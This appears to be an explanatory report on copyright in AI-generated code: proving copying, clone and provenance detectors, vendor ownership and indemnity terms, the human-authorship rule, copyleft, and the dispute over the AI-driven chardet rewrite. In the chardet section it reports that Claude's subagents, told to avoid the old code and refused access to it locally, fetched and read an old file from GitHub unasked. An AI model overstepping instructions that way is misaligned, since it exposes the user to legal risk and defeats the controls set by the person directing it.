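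According to Xu and colleagues, an owner in the United States can prove copying by showing that the other side had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Without evidence of access, the similarity must be so striking that it rules out independent creation. Courts consider, among other things, how complex the shared parts are.

Shared bugs are also evidence of copying, but sometimes weaker evidence than they seem. For example, Ruth's function and the `re.findall` alternative both return 0 for the input "90", even though they use different methods.

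An outsider can't easily prove access when the supplier keeps its training data secret, but access is a reasonable guess if Ruth's repository was public. Lena may still be liable even though she never saw the repository, because people can infringe copyright without knowing it. Courts haven't settled whether training a model on a work counts as access by the model's user.

Ruth must also show that the copied part includes protected expression. The best-known method comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a decision by a federal appeals court in New York. The court separated one program into levels, from its general purpose down to its individual lines. At each level it filtered out whatever efficiency or outside constraints dictated, and anything already in the public domain. It then compared only what was left with the other program.

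If a court applied this method to Ruth's function, it would filter out the numbers 3600 and 60 because they are facts. The loop over the characters and the check for digits largely follow from the approach she chose, and Python requires words such as `def` and `return`. That would leave some variable names and the arrangement of a few lines. Lena's ten lines might therefore not infringe even if they were proven to be a copy. Much more would remain of a 200-line parser with its own error messages and data structures.

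Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, show why filtering matters for automatic detectors too. They had coding agents rewrite six open-source projects. The rewrites used 54% of the outside libraries that the originals used, compared with about 10% for unrelated projects. But when one of the researchers wrote programs for the same tasks without copying the originals, those programs shared just as many libraries. The overlap is not good evidence of copying, because programs that do the same task, such as swapping faces in a video, need much the same libraries.

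### Checking a suggestion

The easiest check is a filter built into the tool, such as Copilot's setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. There is little reason to leave it off, especially as some suppliers' indemnities depend on using such a filter. But a filter can find only code that the supplier has indexed, and it can miss a copy in which the names have been changed. In October 2022 the programmer Tim Davis complained on Twitter that Copilot, with this setting on, still produced large chunks of his LGPL code without attribution.

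Filters also flag harmless code. GitHub estimated in 2021 that only about 17% of the matches its filter found, apparently counting repeats, were quotations of any interest. Most of the others were boilerplate, standard code that programmers repeat with little change.

For longer or more distinctive code, Lena can run a clone search, which looks for similar code elsewhere. Researchers divide clones into four types: exact copies, copies with new names, copies with some changed statements, and different code that does the same thing. The detectors MOSS and JPlag ignore names and layout, so they still find renamed copies, but they weren't built to find different code with the same behaviour.

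A low score from such a detector therefore doesn't show that the code wasn't copied. Moumoula and colleagues found that rewrites of unrelated projects scored up to 10.5% on JPlag. Of 54 rewrites by agents that had access to the original, 22 scored 10.5% or less against it. The maintainer of the Python library chardet cited a score of 1.29% to defend an AI rewrite, but a score that low could come from an unrelated program or from a rewrite made with access to the original. A high score, by contrast, is good evidence of copying.

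MOSS and JPlag compare code that the user supplies, so Lena first has to find a possible original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for this called HybridSourceTracker. It converts code into lists of numbers to quickly pick out 100 similar snippets, then ranks them by how many short sequences of characters they share with the fragment being checked. The researchers scored each search 1 if the true source came first, a half if it came second, a third if it came third, and so on. In a collection of 100,000 snippets, the average score was 0.90 for fragments of 60 tokens, or six to seven lines. It fell to 0.69 for 30 tokens and 0.11 for seven tokens.

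Those fragments came from real files rather than a model's output, with some names replaced to imitate a model's changes. The test therefore shows that the search can find a source when one exists, but not how often generated code has a source. HybridSourceTracker also needs access to the training data, which most commercial suppliers don't provide.

CodeGenLink, a Copilot extension built by Bifolco and colleagues, searches the web instead. It retrieved 541 links for 201 programming tasks, and the researchers considered only 43 of them highly relevant. With the strictest clone-detection setting, every link it showed the user was relevant. The researchers did not measure how many originals it missed, because nobody had a list of the true sources.

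If Lena finds a match, she needs to know its licence, but this step often fails. CodeGenLink found a licence for about 44% of its links. Most of the others led to blogs and tutorials that gave no clear licence for their code. Of the 240 licences it found, 17 were wrong, often because they covered the web page and not the code. *Detecting Method Level License Conflicts in the Worldwide Software Ecosystem* (Islam, Kaipa and Jansen) notes that many tools assume borrowed code declares its licence, but earlier studies found that it does so only about half the time.

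Even a clearly stated licence can be the wrong one. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) points out that identical snippets may exist under different licences. If Piet copied Ruth's GPL function into a repository labelled MIT, a search might return only his copy, and Lena would think a notice was enough. She should look for the oldest copy she can find and read the file's header as well as the repository's licence. Asking the model for the licence is no substitute, given the models' poor results in LiCoEval.

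What she does next depends on what she has found:

- If the code is under a permissive licence, she can keep it and add the author's notice and the licence text.
- If it is under the GPL, she should replace it unless her company is willing to release the whole program under the GPL when it distributes it.
- If she finds the source but no licence, she needs the owner's permission or different code.
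- If many unrelated projects contain the same few lines and the task leaves little choice about how to write them, she can reasonably keep them and note why.

The safest replacement is a small clean-room rewrite by a colleague who hasn't seen the matching code. Asking the model to "write this differently" is less safe because the matching code is then part of the prompt, and the new version may get a low similarity score but still be a derivative work. If the program doesn't need the function, deleting it is easier than either.

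### What a reviewer would see in a month

Suppose Lena's company accepts 10,000 suggestions a month and runs an automatic detector on all of them. Meeus and colleagues tested several detectors against their behavioural test. The best was a language model asked to judge whether two functions did the same thing. It caught 68% of the equivalent functions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Two functions can behave the same way without one being copied from the other, so these figures are only a stand-in for how accurately the detector would identify copying.

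The lowest rate of copying among the three leading models in LiCoEval was 0.88%. At that rate, 10,000 suggestions would include 88 copies. The detector would flag 60 of them and miss 28. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,912 suggestions, or 99. The reviewer would see 159 alarms, 38% of them correct.

| Assumed share of copies | Copies | True alarms | Missed copies | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
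|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009% (GitHub, everyday use) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 0.88% (LiCoEval, DeepSeek-Coder-V2) | 88 | 60 | 28 | 99 | 38% |
| 2.01% (LiCoEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 201 | 137 | 64 | 98 | 58% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes with the copying rate, because almost all the suggestions are original in every case, but the rate does affect whether checking them is worthwhile. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, a reviewer at GitHub's rate spends about 17 hours a month and finds about one copy every seven weeks. GitHub's rate is probably closer to ordinary use than LiCoEval's, although it comes from a much older model.

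A detector that compares only the text needs less computation but does worse. In the same tests, text comparisons caught 26% to 29% of the equivalent functions at the same false alarm rate. At a copying rate of 0.88%, the reviewer would see 23 to 26 true alarms along with the 99 false ones, and the detector would miss more than 60 copies.

These figures also overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the researchers compared each generated function with one known original. Lena's company doesn't know the original, so it has to compare each suggestion with many candidates, and each comparison could raise a false alarm.

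A stricter filter would avoid most of this work. At the rates in GitHub's study, its 60-word filter would flag about ten suggestions in 10,000, and about two of those would be real quotations. GitHub did not measure how many copies the filter missed. The company could cut the false alarms further by ignoring any match shorter than, say, 20 lines, but then it would miss any copy of Ruth's function.

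## Working out who owns generated code and who pays if it infringes

Even a careful search will miss some copies, so Lena also needs to know who pays if someone sues over one. She may also wonder whether she owns the rest of the generated code. The tool's terms bind only the supplier and the user, although many users look there for both answers and stop when they read that they own the output. Copyright law determines whether Lena can stop strangers from copying the code, and a contract with the supplier can't change that. A generated function may belong to Lena, to Ruth if the model copied it from her, or to nobody.

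### What the contract gives the user

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern individual accounts, assign to the user all of OpenAI's "right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. Its terms for business customers use nearly the same wording. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also assign Anthropic's rights in the output, but only to customers who comply with the rest of the terms. GitHub assigns nothing and states only that it doesn't claim ownership. Google's terms took the same approach in 2025.

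The words "if any" matter most here because a supplier can transfer only the rights it has. If nobody at OpenAI wrote Lena's ten lines, OpenAI probably never had a copyright in them. The clause protects her from a later claim by OpenAI but doesn't give her ownership she can enforce against anyone else. For the same reason, it makes little difference that GitHub disclaims ownership while the others assign it.

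OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output, and it doesn't assign their output to Lena. If a competitor gets the same function from his own prompt, he hasn't copied hers, so she would have no claim against him even if she held a copyright.

The suppliers differ more on whether customers may compete with them. OpenAI forbids customers to use output to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions for businesses. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to build any "competing product or service". Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, so a customer who used Claude to write a rival agent would break the contract even without training a model. GitHub's main terms contain no such ban.

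These bans bind the account holder, not other people who get the code. If Lena publishes a generated library, a stranger who trains a model on it has no contract with her supplier. The supplier could hardly sue him for copyright infringement either, because it has given away whatever rights it had.

### Who gets an indemnity

An indemnity is a supplier's promise to cover a customer's costs if a third party sues over the product's output. Microsoft, IBM and Google announced indemnities for their AI tools in September and October 2023, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI Created Content*. The promises mostly cover business customers.

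| Supplier | Plans with an indemnity for output | Plans without one |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Business, Enterprise | All individual plans, free or paid |
| OpenAI | API; ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Individual ChatGPT plans; apparently ChatGPT Business |
| Anthropic | Paid use of the API, Team and Enterprise | Free, Pro and Max |
| Google (2025 terms) | Gemini Code Assist Standard and Enterprise | Gemini Code Assist for individuals |

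Small companies that pay for ChatGPT Business may be surprised that the indemnity does not cover that plan. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer it to API customers and "Enterprise" customers, and the definition of "Enterprise" excludes ChatGPT Business.

According to Anthropic, the consumer terms apply to Claude Code when someone uses it through a Free, Pro or Max plan, and the commercial terms apply when they use it through the API or a Team or Enterprise plan. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer usually has no supplier to turn to.

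Some individual users must indemnify the supplier. GitHub requires individual users to cover its costs if someone sues it over output those users put into their products. Anthropic requires the same of its consumer customers for any product they build with its services. OpenAI's terms for individuals impose this duty only on businesses and organisations.

If Lena claims against the supplier instead, she may not recover much. OpenAI limits its liability to individual users to the higher of $100 and the last 12 months' fees, and Anthropic to the higher of $100 and six months' fees. On a $20 monthly subscription, the limit is $240 for OpenAI and $120 for Anthropic.

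### How a business can lose its cover

GitHub promises to defend Business and Enterprise customers over "unmodified suggestions" if they set the matching-code filter to "Block". Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* also allows customers to have the filter label matches instead, but they must then comply with the licences it cites. Customers who make a claim must show that they met the requirements, so they should keep a record of the setting.

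It is less clear whether GitHub's protection against infringement claims still applies after a programmer edits a suggestion. ConductAtlas' *Third Party Claims Defense Applies to Copilot* quotes the main clause of the older Copilot contract, which extends the customer's existing protection to "the Suggestions you receive" without requiring that they stay unmodified. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, that contract applies to licences bought directly from GitHub before 5 March 2026, and new terms for all its generative AI services apply to later ones. A company that depends on the protection should ask GitHub whether editing ends it.

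It is also uncertain whether code from coding agents is covered. *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls*, a November 2025 post by a Microsoft employee (jorgebalderas, 2025), noted that the filter did not yet apply to Copilot's coding agent. Customers therefore couldn't use it to block matches in the agent's output, and the post doesn't explain whether that output is covered anyway.

GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) extends the indemnity to preview features for customers with a GitHub Customer Agreement or a Microsoft volume licence. OpenAI excludes its beta services from any indemnity.

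OpenAI's indemnity for finished services has six exclusions. It doesn't apply where:

- the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe;
- the customer disabled or ignored a relevant filter, citation or safety feature;
- someone modified the output or combined it with products from outside OpenAI;
- the customer had no right to use the prompt or fine-tuning files;
- the claim concerns a trademark used in trade;
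- the output came from a third party's offering.

Read literally, OpenAI's exclusion for modified or combined output would remove most of the cover, since programmers nearly always edit generated code or combine it with other code. Anthropic has similar exclusions, but they apply only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the modification or combination. If Lena pastes ten copied lines unchanged into her own program and Ruth sues over those lines, the combination did not cause the claim, so Anthropic should still have to defend her. OpenAI's exclusion has no such limit, so its customers have more reason to negotiate.

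Neither company caps what it will pay under its output indemnity. An indemnity covers legal costs and awards, but a court may also order Lena to stop distributing her program. Anthropic does not promise to replace the code or make up for her lost sales.

### Why copyright requires a human author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture, naming his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the author must be human. The judges pointed to rules that make no sense for a machine: US copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, the author's family can inherit rights in it, and transferring it takes a signature. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which appears to settle the point, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human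 Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

*Thaler* matters less to most programmers than it seems, because they want to know how much a person has to contribute to count as the author, and don't want to name Claude as the author. Thaler did argue that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this argument too late, so the court did not consider it.

In a January 2025 report on copyrightability, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with the systems then available, prompts alone don't give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. A prompt mostly conveys ideas, and the system determines how they are expressed. But people can own the copyright in their own material that remains recognisable in the output, in creative changes they make to the output, and in an original selection or arrangement of generated parts.

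*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in a federal trial court in Colorado, tests that view. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, Allen compares his work with photography, which the Supreme Court recognised as authorship in 1884. The Copyright Office opposed him in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in January. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* explains that the Office will protect such works only if applicants limit their claims to their own contributions. The case had not been decided by July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

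Allen's comparison is partly persuasive, because a photographer doesn't draw the picture either. But a photographer chooses the angle, light and moment that the camera records, whereas Midjourney determined many of the visible details that Allen's prompts left open. A compiler is closer to a camera than a coding model is, because a compiler translates a program that someone has already written, while a coding model determines most of the names and statements itself.

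The Office's reasoning may also fit code less well than pictures, because a programmer can specify every name, data type and step in such detail that the prompt is nearly the program. She would then have a good claim to any of her wording that appears in the output.

### Three ways to produce a program

If Lena types "write a function that converts 1h30m into seconds", she contributes only an idea. Nobody owns the resulting code unless the model copied it from someone.

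A programmer has a much better claim to ownership if she does part of the work herself. Suppose she writes a four-page specification and 200 lines that define the program's data structures. The model adds 800 lines, and she rewrites 150 of them. She owns the text of the specification, but not the methods it describes. She can also claim her 200 lines and whatever is original in the 150 she rewrote. The other 650 lines probably belong to nobody, although she may own the way she selected and arranged the parts.

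Suppose Lena gives a coding agent a 60-word goal in the evening and finds 12,000 lines of code in the morning. She runs the tests, reports three bugs and accepts the corrected version. This takes skill, but a report like "the login page is slow" gives the agent a goal without specifying how to write the code. On the Copyright Office's view, she owns almost none of the code. A win for Allen would help her most if she had given the agent hundreds of specific instructions.

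Contributors to *Who owns the code Claude wrote?*, a thread on the FreeBSD operating system's forum, recommend keeping transcripts of prompts as evidence of creative input. This is good advice, though a transcript may also show how little the programmer contributed. Saving the programmer's own changes separately from the agent's would provide better evidence, because it would show which lines the programmer wrote.

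### Outside the United States

EU law protects a program only if it is the author's own intellectual creation, so the result there is probably much the same. When a computer generates a work without a human author, British law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, and protection lasts 50 years. Lena could therefore own her overnight program in Britain, but it is unclear whether such a program meets the ordinary requirement of originality, or whether the supplier made some of the arrangements. In December 2024, the British government consulted on abolishing the rule.

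The Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2023 that a man owned a picture he had made with an image generator, because he had chosen the prompts and adjusted the settings. Another court might not extend that reasoning to code. Still, a program that anyone may copy in the United States could have an owner elsewhere, which matters to projects with users worldwide.

### Licensing code that nobody owns

If Lena publishes her 12,000 lines under the MIT licence, she gives people in the United States permission they don't need. Piet can delete her name and sell the code without infringing anything. The same is true under the GPL, but she loses more because he can also keep his changes secret.

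Theo de Raadt, who leads the operating system project OpenBSD, sees this as a reason to refuse generated code. In a message quoted in the FreeBSD thread, he argues that nobody can copyright such code, and his project needs contributors who can grant a licence. A forum member replied that human creative input can make the code copyrightable. A simpler answer is that OpenBSD needs no licence to use code that nobody owns. De Raadt's position makes more sense as a response to uncertainty, since a project can't easily tell which lines are free of copyright and in which countries.

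Copyleft is easier to enforce in a program that combines handwritten and generated code than in one that is entirely generated. Suppose Ruth wrote 20,000 lines of a GPL program and a model generated the other 30,000. If Piet puts the whole program into a closed-source product, he copies her 20,000 lines and needs her permission. Under the GPL, she gives it only if he releases the entire program's source code, including the generated lines that nobody owns.

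Piet can avoid the GPL by taking only a generated module, if he can find one that contains none of Ruth's expression. This is easy when the module sits in its own folder and the project's history labels it as generated, but risky when her lines and the model's alternate within one file. Having a model reword her lines first doesn't make them safe to take.

But the protected share can shrink as agents rewrite the program. If they replace 30% of the remaining handwritten lines each year and nobody writes new ones by hand, 17% are left after five years. Ruth's 20,000 lines would fall to about 3,400. She might still own some of the program's structure, but her case would be harder to prove.

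She would also have more to explain before suing, because the Copyright Office requires applicants for registration to disclose generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. A project that never recorded who or what wrote each part may struggle to do this.

Supporters of copyleft can reply that Ruth's selection and arrangement of the parts deserve protection even if the parts don't. In 2023 the Copyright Office accepted this argument for a comic book, registering the author's text and arrangement but not the pictures made by Midjourney. But a program's arrangement often follows from what works efficiently, and copyright doesn't protect arrangements chosen for that reason. The argument could help Ruth against someone who copies the whole program, but it does little to stop Piet from taking one module.

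Companies with closed products have an easier solution because they can keep their source code secret. Trade secret law can protect valuable secret code whether or not it has a human author, though not against a competitor who develops the same thing independently. Ruth can't use trade secret law for code she has published. The human authorship rule therefore hurts copyleft projects more than companies that keep their source code secret.

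A contract can also restrict the use of code that nobody owns, but it binds only the people who agree to it. Distributing unowned code probably doesn't count as accepting the GPL, since nobody needs a licence to distribute it. Ruth could make people accept a separate agreement before downloading the code, but that agreement wouldn't bind someone who got a copy from a friend.

For now, copyleft is weakest for new, self-contained programs that agents wrote almost entirely. It is much less weakened in older projects with a lot of handwritten code, such as the Linux kernel.

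### A studio and its client

Ilse and Tomas run a two-person software studio. A ferry company pays them $60,000 for a booking system of 30,000 lines. They write or substantially rewrite 4,000 lines themselves. Claude Code, which they use through Ilse's personal Max plan, generates the other 26,000. Their contract states that the client will own the copyright in the entire program and that the program infringes nobody's rights. It sets no limit on what the studio may have to pay.

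The studio can't keep the promise of ownership. It can transfer its rights in the 4,000 lines and in the arrangement of the program, but nobody owns a copyright in most of the rest. The studio would be in breach on the day of delivery, even if the ferry company never noticed. The problem might surface years later, when a buyer for the ferry company has lawyers check what the company owns.

Ilse and Tomas could more usefully offer to assign whatever rights they hold, deliver all the source code, keep it confidential and not reuse it for another ferry company. The client would then get most of what it probably wants from ownership, though it still couldn't stop a competitor from asking Claude for a similar system.

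The warranty of non-infringement is more dangerous because it makes the studio liable even for copying it could not detect. Suppose 40 of the generated lines turn out to be Ruth's GPL code. She complains to the ferry company, which spends $90,000 on lawyers and a settlement, one and a half times the studio's fee, and then bills the studio for that amount. Ilse's Max plan gives the studio no indemnity, and if Ruth also sues Anthropic over the booking system, Anthropic can ask Ilse to cover its costs.

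A Team plan or paid API access would have helped, but Anthropic promises to defend only its customer and the customer's personnel, successors and assigns, which would not include the ferry company. The studio would have to argue that the ferry company's demand under the warranty counts as a third-party claim of infringement. The wording arguably allows this, but Anthropic could reply that the studio chose to promise more than it had to. Upgrading after the complaint wouldn't help, because the indemnity covers only output from paid use under the commercial terms.

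Before signing, Ilse and Tomas should switch to a business plan and tell the client how they plan to write the program. They could then offer a narrower warranty, promising to run agreed checks, not to knowingly copy anyone's code, and to replace any infringing part at their own expense. They should also limit their liability to the $60,000 fee.

If the client insists on the full warranty, the two-person studio could charge more for the risk. A 2% chance of a $90,000 loss costs $1,800 on average, but the studio can't spread that risk over hundreds of projects as a large firm can. The limit on liability is therefore worth more to the studio than a higher fee.

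## Using AI to rewrite a program and change its licence

Because copyright doesn't protect what a program does, anyone may write a new one that does the same job and choose its licence. For decades this took so much work that few people did it just to avoid a licence. A coding agent can now finish such a rewrite in days, but the model behind it may have been trained on the original program.

### How a clean room worked before AI

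In 1982 the start-up Compaq wanted to build a computer that could run software written for the IBM PC. It could buy most of the same parts, but IBM owned the BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine and lets other software use the keyboard, screen and disks. IBM had printed the BIOS source code in a technical manual, so any engineer could read it, but only IBM could sell copies. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) describes how Compaq had one team study the BIOS and write a specification of what it did, and a second team write a new BIOS from that specification.

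Each part of this arrangement gave Compaq evidence for a possible trial. The second team had never seen IBM's code, so IBM could not argue that they had copied it, even from memory. Only the specification passed between the teams, so Compaq could show a judge what the second team had learned about IBM's program. If the specification described only functions, such as what the BIOS does when someone presses a key, any similarity had to come from the task or from chance. Companies often have a lawyer check the specification before the second team sees it and remove anything that looks like the original program's wording or internal design.

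No law requires a clean room, and companies have won without one. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), an NEC engineer had studied Intel's microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, before writing NEC's own. For the trial, NEC had an outsider write similar microcode in a clean room. His version resembled Intel's in many of the places where NEC's did, which helped convince the judge that the similarities came from the task. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), Connectix copied the PlayStation's BIOS while developing a program to play PlayStation games on a computer. A federal appeals court held that the copying was fair use, because the finished product contained none of Sony's code.

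### The chardet rewrite

Computers store text as numbers, and the character each number stands for depends on the encoding. For example, 233 stands for "é" in a common Western European encoding and "й" in a Russian one. The Python library chardet guesses which encoding a file uses. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the LGPL, after translating Mozilla's detector into Python by hand. He withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard took over the project the following year.

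The chardet library now has more than 130 million downloads a month. The LGPL lets companies use it in closed products, but the licence kept it out of Python's standard library, the code that comes with every copy of Python. Blanchard could not change the licence without the other copyright holders' agreement. "Believe me, if we could, I would," he wrote in 2021, according to Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*.

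On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0, which Claude had written under his direction. He kept the package's name and its public API, the functions and options that other programs call, but replaced the LGPL with the MIT licence. He explains in a post that he also wanted to fix the library's performance. Version 6 identified 88% of his test files correctly, up from 65% for version 5.2, but its speed had fallen from 55 files a second to 11.

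He reports that version 7 is 41 times faster than version 6. The chardet *Changelog* (2026) gives that figure for a compiled version and 28 times for ordinary Python, while chardet's *Universal character encoding detector* gives 50 times for the later version 7.3.0.

The rewrite took five days. Blanchard wrote a list of requirements, worked out a design with Claude, and had it start in an empty repository. He told Claude not to look at the old code or use any GPL or LGPL code. He did not type the new code himself, partly because he had worked on the old version for over a decade and didn't want his memory of it to influence the new one. He describes the process as an approximation of a clean room.

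### What Claude read during the rewrite

Blanchard first told critics that he had started "in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree". The transcripts that he later published show that Claude did read some of the old code:

- On the first day, a subagent, a helper process that Claude had started, tried twice to list the old project's files on Blanchard's computer. He refused both times and moved the new project to a different folder.
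- Blanchard himself directed Claude to three old files, for data about encodings and languages and for ways to prepare training text.
- On the second day, Claude read a file from two old versions to see which options their functions accepted, so that it could compare their speed with the new version's.
- On 27 February, subagents fetched the 567-line file `universaldetector.py` from GitHub and read all of it, although Blanchard had not asked them to.

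The last of these is the most serious. Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier and was adding compatibility options, but the file contains parts of the design that chardet took from Mozilla. Blanchard concedes that this was "exactly the kind of exposure I was trying to avoid".

In his defence, Blanchard points out that the version-control program Git attributes 510 of the file's 567 lines to him and only 32 to Pilgrim. This overstates his share, because the command he used, `git blame`, attributes each line to the last person who changed it. A line that Pilgrim wrote and Blanchard later tidied therefore counts as Blanchard's. He can relicense code he wrote from scratch, but not lines he adapted from Pilgrim or Mozilla.

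His log also records that the files for analysing individual encodings and the tables of character frequencies never entered Claude's working context. These contain most of what made the old detector work.

### What the comparisons found

Blanchard compared the versions with JPlag, which reports two similarity scores. The maximum is the percentage of matching code in whichever version has the higher percentage. The average measures the matches against the combined code of both versions, so a very large version lowers it. Between versions 6 and 7, the maximum was 1.30% and the average was 0.04%.

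Accounts of the dispute quote both figures, but the average means little here because version 6 contained more than 280,000 lines of generated tables, while version 7 has about 4,000 lines in total. Version 6 kept the old detection code unchanged, yet its average similarity to version 5.2 was only 3.3%; the maximum was 80%.

JPlag found three matches between versions 6 and 7, totalling 47 tokens. One was a list of imports and another was routine code for reading command-line options. In the third, JPlag had matched a list of language codes with unrelated settings. None of them looks like something Pilgrim could sue over.

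A second tool, Copydetect, compares individual files. It rated one pair 59% similar, but that file has only three lines and just starts the program. The 10% match for `universaldetector.py` deserves more attention because it includes a table of related encodings. Blanchard argues that anyone would arrive at the same table from published standards. But according to his own log, the subagents extracted entries from the old version's table, so at least some of this overlap may be copying. Any copying probably matters little, since the entries are mostly facts about encodings.

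Courts also consider a program's structure, which JPlag and Copydetect measure poorly. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet into Lisp. A similarity checker would find almost nothing in common, yet most people would agree that the Lisp version derived from the original. Pilgrim's own library also began as a translation from one programming language to another.

Blanchard's best evidence is therefore the new design. The old library ran dozens of detectors side by side, each checking the text for one encoding and keeping a running score. Version 7 sends the text through 12 steps in a fixed order, and each step either settles the answer or narrows the list of candidates. The two versions also calculate scores differently.

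The new version shares general techniques with the old one, such as eliminating impossible encodings before comparing character frequencies. Blanchard found the same techniques in detectors from Mozilla, Google and IBM that other programmers had written separately. NEC used similar evidence against Intel. Blanchard's evidence is weaker because IBM's detector drew on the same Mozilla research as chardet, and because he chose the comparisons himself.

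### The objections

Two days after the release, Pilgrim returned to object and insisted that the project go back to the LGPL. He argued that calling version 7 a complete rewrite made no difference, because the maintainers "had ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

Blanchard had access to the old code, but an infringement claim also requires the new code to be similar to the old in elements that copyright protects. Pilgrim did not identify any passage of the old code that survived in the new version. If access were enough, a programmer who maintained a copyleft library could never write a competing one. Willison, citing a comment he had read, calls that result absurd.

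Richard Fontana, a lawyer who helped write version 3 of the GPL and the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring version 7 to be released under the LGPL. Willison quotes him as saying that nobody had identified "copyrightable expressive material" from earlier versions in the new one, or offered another workable argument that it violated the licence. His opinion deserves weight because he has no obvious interest in weakening licences he helped write. But it is based on what people had found by March, and an expert with access to both versions could still find more.

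In a discussion that Beasley (2026) began on a Fedora Linux mailing list, Fontana mainly questioned the use of the MIT licence for code that Claude had written almost entirely, since perhaps nobody owned it. Blanchard then switched to 0BSD, which removes the MIT licence's attribution requirement, a condition he might have been unable to enforce. The switch would not help if the new version did contain protected LGPL code, because he had no right to put that code under either licence.

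In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker says Fontana is probably right about copyright and calls the chardet rewrite one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, goes further in *AI And The Ship of Theseus* (2026), arguing that a program written from scratch is "a new ship" even if it behaves like the old one. He admits he is biased, because he had wanted chardet under a different licence for years. He also says Blanchard gave Claude only the API and the test suite, which the transcripts contradict.

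Willison leans towards accepting the rewrite but finds both sides credible. Kladaric's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* is the most forceful reply to Ronacher. He argues that a low similarity score may only show that the laundering worked, and repeats a question from the debate about why it would be any different to put leaked Windows source code through a model and publish the result.

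Anyone may lawfully read chardet, whereas people who use leaked code risk a claim for trade secret theft. The comparison is still fair on copyright alone, because Microsoft would have the same difficulty as Pilgrim if the new program contained nothing that copyright protects in Windows.

Kladaric's criticism of the name is more persuasive. He argues that Blanchard should not have called the code independent while publishing it as the next version of chardet. Blanchard replies that a new name would have split the users and left most of them on the slow version. Meeker treats this as a trademark question and thinks that after so many years Blanchard may effectively control the name. The name doesn't affect whether Blanchard copied anything, but keeping it meant that projects that update automatically received the disputed code without choosing it.

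### Can a trained model be a clean room?

Meeker suggests that an AI can act as a "neutral actor" between the person who knows the old code and the one who needs the new code. That would work only if the model had not been trained on the old code. Blanchard accepts that Claude was trained on chardet. The popular Requests library used to include a complete copy of chardet, so the code probably appeared many times in the training data.

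Blanchard tested how much of the old library Claude could describe without searching for anything. Claude described the main components, the tables that check which bytes may follow one another, and the method for breaking ties. But it left out three detectors, got a formula wrong, and invented names for three states that the old code identifies only by number. Blanchard concludes that Claude understood the architecture thoroughly but could not reliably reproduce the source code.

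This is weak evidence about exact copying, because a model that describes a file badly may still be able to continue it word for word. Running the usual memorization test on each old file would show more. The mistakes are also less reassuring if the dispute is over structure, because Claude mostly got the structure right. But the finished program uses a different structure, which helps Blanchard.

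A model can't serve as a clean room in the strict sense if it was trained on the program it is replacing. A clean room is meant to prove that the writer had no access to the original code, and telling a model to ignore that code doesn't remove it from the model's parameters. The person giving the instructions can also introduce old code. Blanchard knew the original, and he also designed the replacement and reviewed every part of it. At Compaq, the people who had read IBM's code had no part in writing the new BIOS.

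But a model can't have trained on code that did not exist when its training ended. Opus 4.6, the Claude model Blanchard used, could have trained on chardet 5.2 but not on version 6, which came out three days before he began the rewrite. This didn't help him, because the code he had to avoid was much older. For a program published last month, though, a model trained before then could serve as a real clean room if nobody showed it the source.

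A developer could also choose a model whose makers publish the training data, then search that data for the old program. The search might miss a translated or heavily edited copy, but it would still provide better evidence than anything a customer can learn about Claude's training data.

In all other cases, the developer has to concede access to the old code and base any defence on the finished new code. Moumoula and colleagues showed that a low similarity score can't prove independence, but the law requires only that the new program take none of the old one's protected expression. On the evidence published so far, chardet 7 probably meets that standard. Blanchard's stronger claim, that it is "an independent work", is much harder to defend.

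### Where the dispute stands

Version 7 is still available under 0BSD, the licence Blanchard has applied to all its releases since 24 March. There is no public report of a lawsuit. US law gives copyright owners three years to sue, so Pilgrim still has time, but a lawsuit would be expensive and he would have to show what Claude copied.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that enforces copyleft licences, is analysing the case. Bradley Kuhn, who leads the work and posts as bkuhn, has promised to publish the results but warned that they would take a long time, and none appear to have been published yet. Meanwhile, he advises anyone who uses chardet commercially to call a lawyer.

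Several distributors are staying with the old version. In July, *python3-chardet* (Anavi, 2026) proposed an upgrade to version 7.4.3, but the Yocto Project, which makes tools for building Linux systems for devices, rejected it. According to a note from May in Yocto's records, the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora were also avoiding version 7.

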